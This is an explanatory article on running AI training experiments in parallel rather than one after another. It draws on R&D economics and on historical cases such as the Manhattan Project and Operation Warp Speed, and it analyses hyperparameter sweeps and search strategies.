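# Running AI experiments in parallel instead of waiting for each result

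## Why AI experiments wait for one another

Parallel experimentation in AI research means running several experiments at once instead of waiting for each to finish before choosing the next. It uses more compute (machine time on specialised chips) to save calendar time. Researchers cannot work out on paper which internal design of a model learns best, or how fast to train it. They have to build a version and measure it, which takes hours, days or weeks, and then use the result to decide what to build next.

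Waiting for experiments matters more as AI systems take over AI research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make progress perhaps 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. The numbers are weakly supported, since they come from five people in the interviewers' own networks, but the constraint follows from how training works.

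### What happens in a training run

A language model is a neural network, a formula with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run sets the weights. At each step, the program feeds the network a batch of text, measures how badly the network predicted it (the loss), and moves every weight a little in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers must fix before the run starts, such as the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and the batch size, which sets how much text each step uses. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights on disk, usually with whatever else the program needs to resume training. An intermediate checkpoint is one saved before the end of training.

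Training steps have to run in order, because each starts from the weights that the last one produced. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company built a small language model called SmolLM3, describes the company's standard small test. It trains a model with one billion weights on 45 billion tokens (pieces of words), which takes about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The published configuration uses roughly 1.5 million tokens per step, so the test takes about 30,000 steps. A researcher who thinks thirty times faster will write the code and read the graph sooner, but the training run will still take a day and a half.

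More chips can shorten each training step by splitting the batch among them, but they must also exchange results at every step, and past some number of chips the exchange cancels the time saved. Large runs take a long time even on large clusters. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) counted about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32-billion-weight reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. Pretraining, the long initial phase on general text, and two shorter stages that extend it took about 47 of those days. Post-training, which turns the raw model into one that reasons and follows instructions, took about nine. The team had already developed its recipe on models of seven billion weights or fewer, so the 56 days included little research beyond some tuning near the end.

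Results from a half-finished run can also be misleading. For *ArchSpace*, a public platform for testing model designs, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the same one-billion-weight model eleven times with different learning rates and batch sizes. Each run held its learning rate steady after a warm-up and then lowered it over the last fifth of the steps. The run with the lowest loss just before that final decay finished last, and the run in eighth place finished first. All eleven ended within one percent of the best loss, but small differences usually decide a search for the best setting. Hugging Face saw a milder version of this when it compared two schedules for lowering the learning rate. One led for most of training, and the other caught up only in the final phase.

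### Three reasons to wait

Long runs would slow research much less if every experiment could start on the same day. Researchers delay experiments for three reasons, and each calls for a different kind of parallel work.

One reason to wait is to save money, since an earlier attempt may succeed and make the next unnecessary. Suppose that either of two methods might fix a fault in training, and that one fix is enough. A lab could try both today, but it may avoid a needless attempt by trying one first and turning to the other only if the first fails. Economists have studied this choice in industrial research. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that backing more approaches is worthwhile when the benefits are larger and when any single approach is less likely to succeed. To avoid waiting, a lab can run the attempts side by side and accept that some will turn out to be unnecessary.

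A harder obstacle is that even when chips are free, a lab may not know which experiment is worth running until an earlier result comes in. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* points out that the best learning rate generally depends on the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections). A careful search for the best learning rate of one design therefore loses most of its value if the lab then picks another design. Hugging Face worked through a longer chain of dependent experiments for SmolLM3. It tested changes to the architecture and training one at a time, and each change that passed became part of the baseline for testing the next. Its recommended order has five steps, starting with a way to share weights between the model's input and output layers. The company tested changes separately because when several go in together and the model improves,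 nobody knows which of them caused the improvement, and some changes help or undermine one another.

When the next experiment depends on a result the lab doesn't have yet, the lab can guess the result and start the experiment that would follow, or start experiments for several possible results at once. Sometimes it can also rephrase the question so that fewer experiments depend on earlier results. Hugging Face notes that with enough compute, a team could test each change individually, then remove each one in turn from the full combination. Some of the waiting in that five-link chain was therefore due to limited compute.

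In other cases, the next experiment needs something the previous one produces, such as model weights. Post-training starts from a pretrained model, so even a researcher who knew exactly how pretraining would turn out could not begin post-training until the weights existed. Researchers can still overlap the stages, for instance by rehearsing post-training on an intermediate checkpoint or a smaller stand-in model while the main run continues.

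A single wait can have more than one of these causes. After their eleven pretraining runs, Wang and colleagues trained further on long documents, starting every later run from the checkpoint they had selected. They needed that checkpoint to exist, and they needed to know which of the eleven it was. With enough compute, a lab could avoid waiting for the selection by continuing from all eleven. It would still have to wait for the checkpoints themselves, because guessing which run will be best doesn't produce its checkpoint.

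### An experiment tree

Suppose a lab has two candidate architectures, A and B. It compares them in small runs, tunes the winner by trying a low, a middle and a high learning rate, and then trains the tuned winner at larger scale to see whether it still does well. Each of these three experiments may contain several runs, such as the two in the comparison and the three in the tuning. For simplicity, each experiment takes one day in this example, although in practice the large test would take longer.

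An experiment tree is a diagram in which each node is an experiment and each possible result leads to a different next experiment. The top node here is the comparison of A and B. Its two possible results, "A wins" and "B wins", lead to "tune A" and "tune B". Each tuning has three possible results, which gives six different large-scale tests, from "A at the low rate" to "B at the high rate". The tree has 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 experiments. A lab that waits for every result follows one path from top to bottom and runs three of them.

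Four terms describe how a lab moves through such a tree:

- **Serial depth** is the number of experiments, or rounds of experiments, that must follow one another because each needs the result of the one before. For the lab that waits, it is three.
- **Breadth** is the number of experiments running at the same time. For the lab that waits, it is one.
- A **round** is a set of experiments that start together, before any of their results is in. Google describes model tuning in these terms: pick a goal for the round, design the experiments, learn from the results, decide whether to adopt the change, and begin again.
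- A **speculative experiment** is one that starts before the result that would show whether anyone needs it.

Suppose the lab instead starts "tune A" and "tune B" on the first day, alongside the comparison. Both tunings are speculative because they start before the lab knows which architecture wins, and the round has a breadth of three. By evening the lab knows the winning architecture and its best learning rate, so it can run the large test on day two. This reduces serial depth from three to two, but the lab discards one experiment, the tuning of the losing architecture. Speculating further ahead means covering more branches, and their number multiplies at every level of the tree.

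It is debatable whether that discarded tuning was a waste. Google says comparing architectures is fair only if researchers tune the learning rate separately for each. A lab that followed this advice would drop the separate comparison, tune both designs on day one and compare the best run of each. This takes six small runs instead of the five needed by a lab that waits for each result, but it finishes a day earlier and its choice of winner is more trustworthy. Choosing the architecture first and tuning it second is partly a way to save runs, and it risks picking the wrong design. With twenty architectures and fifty settings, it would save many more runs, needing 70 small runs instead of the 1,000 required to tune everything.

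*ArchSpace* follows a similar procedure. Wang and colleagues compare a proposed design with a baseline at five small compute budgets. They then move to a one-billion-weight model and about 150 billion tokens, where they search over learning rates and batch sizes if nobody has yet found good ones. They hoped to shorten that search with a formula fitted to the small runs. The formula gave them a starting point, but the learning rate they chose was about 3.6 times what it predicted for that batch size. If they had skipped the extra round and relied on the formula, they would have trained with a worse setting. Small runs that stand in for large ones are called proxy experiments, and the better they predict, the more of the later rounds a lab can safely skip.

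### Throughput and serial depth

Throughput is the number of experiments a lab completes per hour or per day. It is easy to mistake a rise in throughput for faster research on any one question. The three-step example shows how far the two can come apart:

| How the lab works | Experiments run | Days | Experiments per day | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project, waiting for each result | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
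| Ten such projects side by side | 30 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| One project, chips twice as fast | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| One project, both tunings on day one | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Running ten projects side by side multiplies throughput by ten, but each project still takes three days. The last two rows reach the same throughput in different ways. Faster chips shorten every step in the sequence, while speculation removes a step, and a lab could do both.

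SmolLM3 shows the same gap in practice. Hugging Face ran more than 100 tests during its development over roughly 25 to 30 days of testing, or about three or four a day. That rate doesn't show how many tests had to follow one another, but the recommended order for the architecture and training changes alone had five steps in sequence.

A lab can therefore use extra compute to run a big experiment faster or to run more experiments in parallel. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew this distinction in a June 2017 email that the company later published, and credited 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. That was one researcher's rough judgement, made before today's large language models existed. The economist Phil Trammell draws the distinction more sharply in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues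 that more compute lets a lab run more streams of experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each stream. This is part of why he expects a ceiling on how much parallel research can achieve at any given time. His claim is slightly overstated for a single training run, which extra chips can speed up until the time spent exchanging results outweighs the gain. It holds for a chain of runs that need one another's results, unless the lab starts runs based on guesses about earlier results or finds a way to merge the rounds.

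Wall-clock time, the time that passes on the calendar, ties these quantities together. If all rounds take equally long, then

wall-clock time = serial depth × (running time of a round + time to prepare it)

where preparation covers reading the last results, deciding what to do and writing the code. Suppose that in the three-step project each round runs for a day and takes a day to prepare. The project lasts six days. Researchers who think thirty times faster cut each day of preparation to 48 minutes, and the project then takes about 3.1 days, not quite twice as fast. From there, even infinitely fast thinking would save only another two and a half hours. Starting both tunings on day one, and so removing one round, would save a full day.

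## Several approaches to the same step at once: theory and the record of war and industry

The simplest case for parallel work is a single problem with many candidate solutions, any one of which would do. Suppose a training run keeps breaking down because its loss spikes every few thousand steps, and the researchers have ten possible fixes. Each fix takes one day to test and has a one-in-five chance of working. The lab could test one a day and stop at the first success, or test all ten on the first day.

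Economists studied this choice during the Cold War in their work on weapons. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, Scherer (1966) assumed that every approach has the same chance of success, costs the same and takes the same time. He also assumed that approaches succeed or fail independently and that a second success adds nothing. The ten fixes meet these conditions, so his formulas apply directly.

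### The price of a day

Call the chance that one approach works p, and the chance that it fails q, which is 1 − p. All N approaches fail with probability q multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one works is

P(success) = 1 − q^N

With ten fixes and q = 0.8, this comes to 89%. The schedule affects how long the lab waits and how many tests it runs, but not the 89%.

Testing everything at once costs ten tests and takes one day, whatever the results. In series, the lab always runs the first test, runs the second only if the first failed (probability q), runs the third only if the first two failed (probability q²), and so on. The expected number of tests is

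1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1) = (1 − q^N) / (1 − q)

which is 0.893 / 0.2, or about 4.5. Since the lab runs one test a day, the expected time is also about 4.5 days. With bad luck it is much longer: there is a 13% chance that the lab will still be testing on the tenth day.

Between these extremes, the lab can test in rounds. With two rounds of five, it runs the second only if all five fixes in the first fail, which has a probability of 0.8^5, or 33%. The expected number of tests is then 5 + 0.33 × 5 = 6.6, and the expected time is 1.33 days.

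| Schedule | Expected tests | Expected days | Extra tests per day saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 4.5 | 4.5 | |
| Two a day | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Five a day | 6.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| All ten at once | 10 | 1 | 10.3 |

Going from one test a day to two saves two days and requires half a test more. The last step, from five a day to all ten at once, saves about eight hours and requires 3.4 more tests. Scherer showed that, in general, each further cut in the expected time costs more than the one before, a relationship he called the time-cost trade-off. The trade-off gets steeper as a lab demands more certainty of success. For a 50% chance of overall success, running everything at once cost about 1.4 times as much as spreading the work over 25 periods, and for a 99% chance it cost 4.3 times as much.

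The schedule also affects how many approaches are worth trying. If all ten fixes run together, the tenth raises the chance of success by only 2.7 percentage points, so it is worth running only if a working fix is worth at least 37 tests. In series, the lab runs the tenth fix only after the other nine have failed. It then has a one in five chance of working, so a working fix needs to be worth only five tests.

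Rounds can differ in size. In a larger example, Scherer gave each approach a 5% chance of success and planned 60 of them, for a 95% chance that at least one would succeed within six periods. The cheapest schedule ran 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 approaches. Later periods get more because the lab pays for a late approach only if everything before it has failed, and the last 17 have only an 11% chance of being needed. A few early attempts still make sense, since one of them may succeed and make the rest unnecessary.

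This refinement matters less than using rounds at all. By Scherer's formula, the rising schedule uses 23 approaches on average, compared with 23.8 for a steady ten per period and 60 for everything at once. It also takes 2.9 periods on average, compared with 2.4 for the steady ten. It suits a lab that has a fixed deadline and doesn't need the answer sooner. For a lab that wants the answer early, putting more of the approaches at the start worked slightly better in Scherer's trials.

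Real research departs from these assumptions in several ways, which don't all favour the same method. If a failed fix helps to show what is wrong with the training run, the next fix will be better chosen, which favours working in series. If some approaches are clearly more promising than others, trying the best first shortens the wait, so parallel work has less time to save. But a lab may want the best of several successes and not just the first, in which case the extra successes from a parallel round have value.

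In 2011 Scherer simulated the search for the best result as darts thrown at a board of 100 hidden payoffs, most of them small and a few very large. If each throw cost $6,000, a player who could see the board and aim perfectly would hit only the 22 or so squares worth more than that. A player throwing blind made the most profit with about 50 throws, more than twice as many. The results were noisy, and 20 throws earned about four-fifths as much. Still, the simulation suggests that researchers who can't tell good ideas from bad should try more of them when a few are worth a great deal.

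### Parallel prototypes while they are cheap

Scherer's model treats each approach as a single test at a single price, but development projects usually begin with cheap studies and end with expensive construction. Richard Nelson worked on this problem at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. His paper *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) argued for running rival projects in the early, cheap stages, when nobody can yet tell which design is best, and dropping some as the estimates improve. He thought the case was strongest when the technical advance was large and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

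Nelson later illustrated the argument with a fighter aircraft, in an example that Scherer reworked. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. Building two side by side and finishing the better one lowers the expected total to $88 million and 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves an expected $12 million because a good design is $50 million cheaper to finish.

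With more prototypes, the trade-off between cost and time returns. By the same calculation, a third prototype costs a net $2.8 million and saves 4.3 months, and a fourth costs $5.7 million and saves 2.6 months. This fits the RAND group's wider conclusion that parallel trials beyond three or four add little.

Scherer added an option that Nelson had left out, which was to build prototypes one after another. If the Air Force builds a second or third prototype only when the previous ones are poor, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million and the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building three prototypes in parallel costs about $10 million more than building up to three in series, and finishes 19 months sooner. The extra spending is worthwhile if a month saved is worth more than about $540,000, and Nelson had assumed it was worth $1 million.

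Mixing parallel and sequential work usually does best. Scherer calculated the most profitable plans for a problem on which each approach costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a solution earns $25,000 a year. If all the work must happen in the first year, the best plan runs 108 approaches and has a 66% chance of success. If a second year is available, the plan grows to 174 approaches, with an 83% chance of success and an expected time of 1.42 years. The second year brought most of the gain in profit, while a third and fourth added little and extended the expected time to 1.70 and 1.92 years. A lab that pauses once to look at its results therefore gets most of the savings from waiting.

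### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb is the standard example of parallel research, and Nelson used it too. A bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split and release particles that split further atoms. Uranium-235 and plutonium both seemed possible. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium is easier to separate chemically, but it has to be made in a nuclear reactor, and scientists knew almost nothing about it in 1942.

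In May 1942 the leaders of the American atomic bomb project had five routes to fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes James Conant, one of the leaders, arguing for keeping all five. The routes looked equally promising, but one could take six months or a year longer than another, so dropping some might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". General Leslie Groves, who took charge that autumn, said more bluntly that if there was one good method and one promising one, both should be built.

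The leaders were right to doubt their own forecasts. According to Scherer, the favourites for separating uranium in December 1941 were the centrifuge and gaseous diffusion, in which the lighter uranium passes a little more easily through a porous barrier. The centrifuge proved too difficult, and the project cancelled its production plant in November 1942. The diffusion plant, K-25, had trouble with its barrier. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* records that in the summer of 1943 the project cut K-25 back to supplying partly enriched uranium to Y-12, a plant that separated uranium with magnets. If the project had backed only its two favourites, it would have had no uranium bomb in 1945.

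By the spring of 1944 Y-12 was struggling as well. In June Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested adding thermal diffusion, which the project had earlier rejected. This method, which separates uranium isotopes in tall heated columns, could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb, but it could give the other plants a better starting material. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant, S-50. By 1945 the three methods, once alternatives, were used in sequence. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, the share of uranium-235 reached up to 0.9% after S-50, up to 23% after K-25 as more of that plant came into use, and up to 90% after Y-12.

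Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists what each route had cost by the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time:

| Plant | Method | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 | Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Middle step of enrichment |
| Y-12 | Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Final step of enrichment |
| S-50 | Thermal diffusion | $16 million | First step of enrichment |
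| Hanford | Reactors and chemical separation | $390 million | Plutonium |

The three enrichment plants cost about $1 billion of the project's $1.89 billion, and together they supplied one bomb during the war. They weren't equally important. Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)* cites an estimate that S-50 made the uranium available only about a week sooner, but the plant took less than 1% of the budget, and in wartime even a week may have been worth the money.

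In Scherer's model each approach either solves the problem or fails, and by that standard all three enrichment plants would have counted as failures in 1944. Lenfle points out that the plants could work in sequence because they all made the same product at different strengths. Some AI experiments can also be combined. Hugging Face, for example, added successful changes one after another to the SmolLM3 baseline. The formula 1 − q^N understates the value of a parallel round when partial successes add up, and is more accurate when they conflict, as two incompatible architectures do.

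Los Alamos also tried parallel approaches to the bomb's design. Most of the staff worked on a gun that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core from all sides. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium made in a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, so the reaction in a gun would start too soon and the bomb would fizzle. By July the laboratory had accepted that the plutonium gun would never work.

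Oppenheimer moved most of the laboratory to implosion within two weeks. In case the measurements proved wrong, he also had the gun work stopped in a way that let the staff restart it during the next month with little time lost. The laboratory settled the implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July. The backup group had not solved the problem by the time of the crisis, but it had a year of experiments and some important ideas to hand over. Keeping it going had also been cheap, since all of Los Alamos cost $74 million, about 4% of the project's total. The rival bomb designs therefore fit Nelson's advice well, but the rival production plants do not. Groves skipped the pilot stage and built several of the plants at full scale before anyone knew whether they would work, because he valued time more than money.

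### Ballistic missiles

In the 1950s the Air Force ran two missile programmes in parallel. It began Titan in 1955 as a backup in case Atlas, its first intercontinental missile, failed. Both worked, and Atlas entered service in 1959 and Titan in 1962, so the Air Force never needed the backup. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), a blog post on defence procurement, quotes Lenfle and Christoph Loch, who found that the first ballistic missile projects combined parallel trials with trial and error.

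Other missile programmes tested competing approaches to individual components, where a failed approach costs far less than a failed missile. For Polaris, which the US Navy launched from submarines, engineers pursued several ways of steering the rocket by redirecting its exhaust, and Scherer notes that more than one was acceptable. They also tried many materials for a light, strong motor casing. Engineers on the Jupiter missile likewise tried many materials for a coating that would burn away safely as the warhead re-entered the atmosphere.

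Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, found that Polaris's managers concentrated on controlling the design process, whereas the Manhattan Project explored different solutions at the same time. Polaris is therefore stronger evidence for working on components in parallel within a settled design than for developing rival designs of the whole system at once.

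General Bernard Schriever, who led the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, rejected the economists' trade-off. At a meeting in the early 1960s he insisted that the quickest way to develop a missile was also the cheapest. Scherer thought he meant overheads, the costs that continue for as long as a project does.

Suppose, in the example of the ten fixes, that each day of delay costs the lab as much as two tests, because staff are idle and the broken run is holding up other work. Testing one fix a day then costs the equivalent of 13.4 tests, and testing all ten at once costs 12. Schriever would be right that the slow method is more expensive, but testing five a day is cheaper than either, at 9.3. High overheads are a good reason to use fewer rounds, but a single round is cheapest only when they are very high. In this example, a day of delay would have to cost more than ten tests.

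### Operation Warp Speed

The American COVID-19 vaccine programme used several forms of parallel work. The government announced it on 15 May 2020 and aimed to have the first doses ready by January 2021. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office, describes six candidate vaccines, two for each of three technologies. Two carried genetic instructions as messenger RNA, two used a harmless virus to deliver the instructions, and two contained a ready-made viral protein. Only the protein technology had a long record in licensed vaccines.

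US regulators authorised two vaccines for emergency use in December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. Both were about 95% effective, and both used messenger RNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before. Regulators had authorised neither of the two protein vaccines by the end of January 2021, so a programme that backed only that proven technology would have waited longer. By August 2021, when GAO stopped updating its public tracker, regulators had authorised three of the vaccines.

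The companies also overlapped stages that normally follow one another. A phase 1 trial tests a vaccine's safety in a small group of volunteers, while these phase 3 trials enrolled 30,000 or more people to test whether it prevented disease. All five companies that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1. Each had first collected early data on safety and immune response from a small number of people, which was the part of the phase 1 result it needed to decide whether to proceed. One company told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing data before moving to phase 3, a step that might normally take six months. Much of the time saved therefore came from shorter preparation between rounds, and the rounds themselves still ran partly in order.

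The government also paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. AI researchers do similar speculative work when they tune an architecture before knowing whether it will beat the alternatives. Perna (2021), a general who helped to run the vaccine programme, reported in his Senate testimony, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, that deliveries began within 24 hours of authorisation and passed 20 million doses by the end of 2020. Factories were still a bottleneck. The programme had planned for 300 million doses and received 63.7 million by the end of January.

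Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, estimated the value of this early manufacturing by comparing the capacity that governments and companies built before approval with building none. In their model, the early capacity moved the expected end of vaccination in the United States from October to July 2021, a benefit of about $390 billion. The capacity they recommended would have moved it to March and added another $167 billion for the United States and $1.14 trillion for the world. These are projections from February 2021, and they depend on how the model values the harm of a pandemic in dollars. Still, the estimated benefits are far larger than the spending. The government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020, and Perna put all contracts, including those for treatments, at more than $31 billion.

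### Redundant teams and famous successes

One could object that all three programmes paid for more than they needed. Titan was unnecessary as insurance because Atlas worked, and the country could have managed with fewer vaccines because several succeeded. Ahuja and colleagues, who had recommended a broad portfolio, concede that diversification "has so far not been critical" because so many candidates succeeded. They suggest they may have been lucky or underestimated each vaccine's chances.

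The usual reply is that nobody knew this when the money had to be spent. The history of uranium enrichment supports that reply, because a project that saved money by backing only the favourites of 1941 would have backed the wrong methods. Nelson also objected to calling such work duplication, since the teams were pursuing different designs. But the reply is persuasive only when time is valuable. Building factories for vaccines that may fail is justified when a pandemic costs the world hundreds of billions of dollars a month, but a slightly better setting for a small language model may not justify ten runs when four or five would probably find it.

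These cases are weaker evidence of how well parallel research usually works. People remember the Manhattan Project because it produced a bomb, and a parallel programme that spent as much and failed would be less famous. Scherer found no systematic evidence on how widely organisations use the method, although he saw reasons to think that the well-known cases are not unusual. Nobody repeated any of these projects with a serial schedule for comparison. Each also had other advantages, such as political support and some of the best scientists in the world, so the record doesn't separate the effect of parallel approaches from that of money and talent.

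Lenfle argues that the Manhattan Project's nearly unlimited resources don't weaken its lessons, because those resources left its managers free to try many strategies. That is reasonable for learning how to manage parallel work, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the work is worth the money on an ordinary budget.

In industry, the chemical company DuPont made 81 related compounds in 1934 during the search that led to nylon, and took five of them into further experiments. Nelson recommended the same narrowing, from many cheap attempts to a few expensive ones. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. These totals measure how widely the inventors searched, but not how many tests ran at the same time, so we can't tell from them how much waiting was avoided.

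### Approaches that fail together

The formula 1 − q^N depends heavily on approaches failing independently. Scherer doubted that they do inside a single organisation, where rival teams tend to follow the ideas their leaders favour. His example was the Air Force's early work on bringing warheads back through the atmosphere, which concentrated on heat sinks, masses of metal that absorb the heat. Adding teams did little to protect against the heat sink itself being the wrong idea.

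Warp Speed had a similar weakness. Its three technologies could fail in different ways in manufacture or safety, but all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If the spike had been a poor target, all six could have failed. Ahuja and colleagues assumed a modest correlation between the outcomes of vaccines with similar designs.

The ten fixes show how much a shared flaw can cost. Suppose that all ten rest on the same diagnosis, that the learning rate is too high, and that the diagnosis has an even chance of being right. If it is wrong, every fix fails. If it is right, each has a 40% chance of working. Any single fix still has a 20% chance, exactly as before, so a lab that judged them one by one would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one works is now

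0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10) = 0.497

or about 50%, compared with 89% for independent fixes. More fixes of the same kind can never raise it above 50%. Most of them are also wasted. The first three already give a 39% chance, and the other seven together add about ten percentage points.

Choosing better fixes helps more than testing more of them. If five fixes assume that the learning rate is too high and the other five assume that the training data are faulty, and each diagnosis independently has a 50% chance of being right, the lab's chance of success rises to 71%, though it still runs ten tests on the same day.

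## Sweeps and batches: how many rounds of experiments a question needs

A lab testing ten candidate fixes for a broken training run needs only one of them to work. When it tunes a model, however, it wants the best combination of several settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers. It can look for that combination with a sweep, a set of training runs that differ only in those settings and can all start on the same day. How much the lab loses by not looking at some results before choosing the remaining runs varies enormously between kinds of problems.

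### Grid search and random search

The simplest sweep is a grid, in which the lab picks a few values for each setting and runs every combination. Each added setting multiplies the number of runs. Four values for each of five settings make 4^5 = 1,024 runs, and a sixth setting with four values makes 4,096.

Random search instead draws a value for every setting at random in each run. Suppose the learning rate matters a lot and a second setting hardly matters. A three-by-three grid uses nine runs to try only three learning rates, while nine random runs try nine. Bergstra and Bengio used this example in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012) to explain why random search found neural networks as good as those from a grid, or better, in a small fraction of the computing time. On most of their data sets only a few settings mattered, but these differed from one data set to the next,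 so nobody could have designed the right grid in advance. Random search is also practical on a large cluster, because the lab can add runs or ignore crashed ones without spoiling the design.

Bergstra and Bengio also ran a harder test on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network with 32 settings to tune. They compared random search with a combination of grid search and manual tuning by experts, who adjusted the settings as results came in. Random search did equally well on four of seven data sets, better on one and worse on two. Bergstra had already reported in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011) that random search was unreliable for these networks, and that methods that choose each trial based on earlier ones beat the best previous results. A single round of random search is a strong baseline, but on a hard enough problem it is still worth waiting for some results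 before choosing more trials.

### Factorial designs

A factorial design is a grid for measuring the effect of each change, usually with every change either on or off. Its main advantage over testing changes one at a time is that it reveals interaction effects, the amounts by which two changes made together do better or worse than the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose a larger batch lowers a model's score by one point, a higher learning rate also lowers it by one point, and the two together raise it by three. The separate effects add up to minus two, but the actual change is plus three, so the interaction effect is plus five. A lab that tests one change at a time rejects the larger batch, goes back to its baseline, rejects the higher learning rate too, and never tries them together. A lab that runs all four combinations in parallel (neither change, each alone, and both) finds the improvement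 in one round.

A factorial design also gets more information out of each run. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight runs. Four of those runs include any given change and four don't, so the lab can measure the effect of each change by comparing two averages of four runs. To get averages of four by changing one thing at a time, it would need four runs of the baseline and four of each change, or 16 runs.

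The number of runs in a full factorial design doubles with each added change, so five changes need 32 runs and ten need 1,024. Hugging Face recommended five steps in sequence for the architecture and training of SmolLM3. If each step were a single yes-or-no test, the sequence would need six runs, including the baseline. The baseline and the first change could run side by side, leaving five rounds of a day and a half each, or seven and a half days. The full factorial design would take only a day and a half, but its 32 runs would need 256 chips at once. With 16 properly chosen runs, the lab could still measure every change and every pair of changes, provided that interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

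### The best of many runs

Extra runs in the same round bring less and less. Suppose that the scores in a sweep follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the lab keeps the best run. Its expected lead over the average run, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), grows very slowly:

| Runs in the round | Expected lead of the best run |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
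| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

A lab with 30 runs could instead do three rounds of ten, starting each round from the winner of the one before. If the gains add, it ends up 3 × 1.54 = 4.6 standard deviations ahead, compared with 2.0 for a single round of 30. It would need roughly 300,000 runs to match that in one round.

This comparison assumes that every round offers as wide a spread of improvements as the first. That is plausible when each round tries new ideas on top of the last winner, but not when a lab tunes the same learning rate three times. If the spread halves each round, three rounds gain 1.54 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 2.7. Three rounds still beat one until the spread shrinks to about a quarter of its previous size each round. The comparison also assumes that results follow a bell curve. When a few results are far better than all the others, as in Scherer's simulation with darts, running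 more experiments at once helps more than the table shows.

The best run may also have won by luck, because scores vary with the random starting weights, the order of the training data and the choice of test questions. Suppose this noise spreads the scores as much as the real differences between settings do. If 100 settings are run once each, the top score will on average be 3.5 standard deviations of real quality above the mean, but half of that lead will be luck. Running 50 settings twice each and averaging the scores finds a setting that is about as good. Even if the settings don't differ at all, one of them will appear to be the best. The usual remedy is to rerun the few leaders with new random seeds, which adds a round.

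To handle near-ties, Bergstra and Bengio reported a weighted average of the leading runs' scores on fresh test data, weighting each run by the probability that it was truly the best. In their illustration, a lucky run scores about 77% on the data used for choosing and 80% on the test data. Because other runs also scored about 77% on the first set, averaging lowers the estimate to around 76%.

### Searching an ordered list

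Running many experiments at once works much better when each result rules out a whole range of possibilities. Suppose a lab wants the highest learning rate at which training stays stable. It has 1,000 values in ascending order and knows that every value below the limit works and every value above it fails. Testing the middle value eliminates half of the list, so a lab that does one run at a time finds the limit in ten rounds, because 2^10 = 1,024.

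With nine runs per round, the lab can space them evenly and cut the list into ten parts. The results show which part contains the limit, so 1,000 candidates become 100, then ten, then one. In general, k runs per round cut the list into k + 1 parts, and for n candidates

rounds needed = log base (k + 1) of n, rounded up

| Runs per round | Rounds | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
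| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Cutting ten rounds to three requires only 17 more runs. Going from three to two adds another 35, and going from two to one adds 937. As in Scherer's time-cost trade-off, the last cut in waiting time brings by far the largest increase.

The rule depends on the order and on reliable results. If a borderline learning rate sometimes works and sometimes fails, the lab has to repeat each run, but it can run the repeats in the same round.

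Liu (2026), in *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization*, proved that a rule of this form is the best possible for a related problem. The task is to find a point where a function is nearly flat. The function may have kinks and bumps, but its downward curvature has a limit, ρ. Let ε be the steepness that still counts as flat, and let Δ be the most by which the starting value can exceed the minimum. On a line, with P queries per round, the number of rounds needed is, up to a constant factor,

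1 + log(ρΔ/ε²) / log(P + 1)

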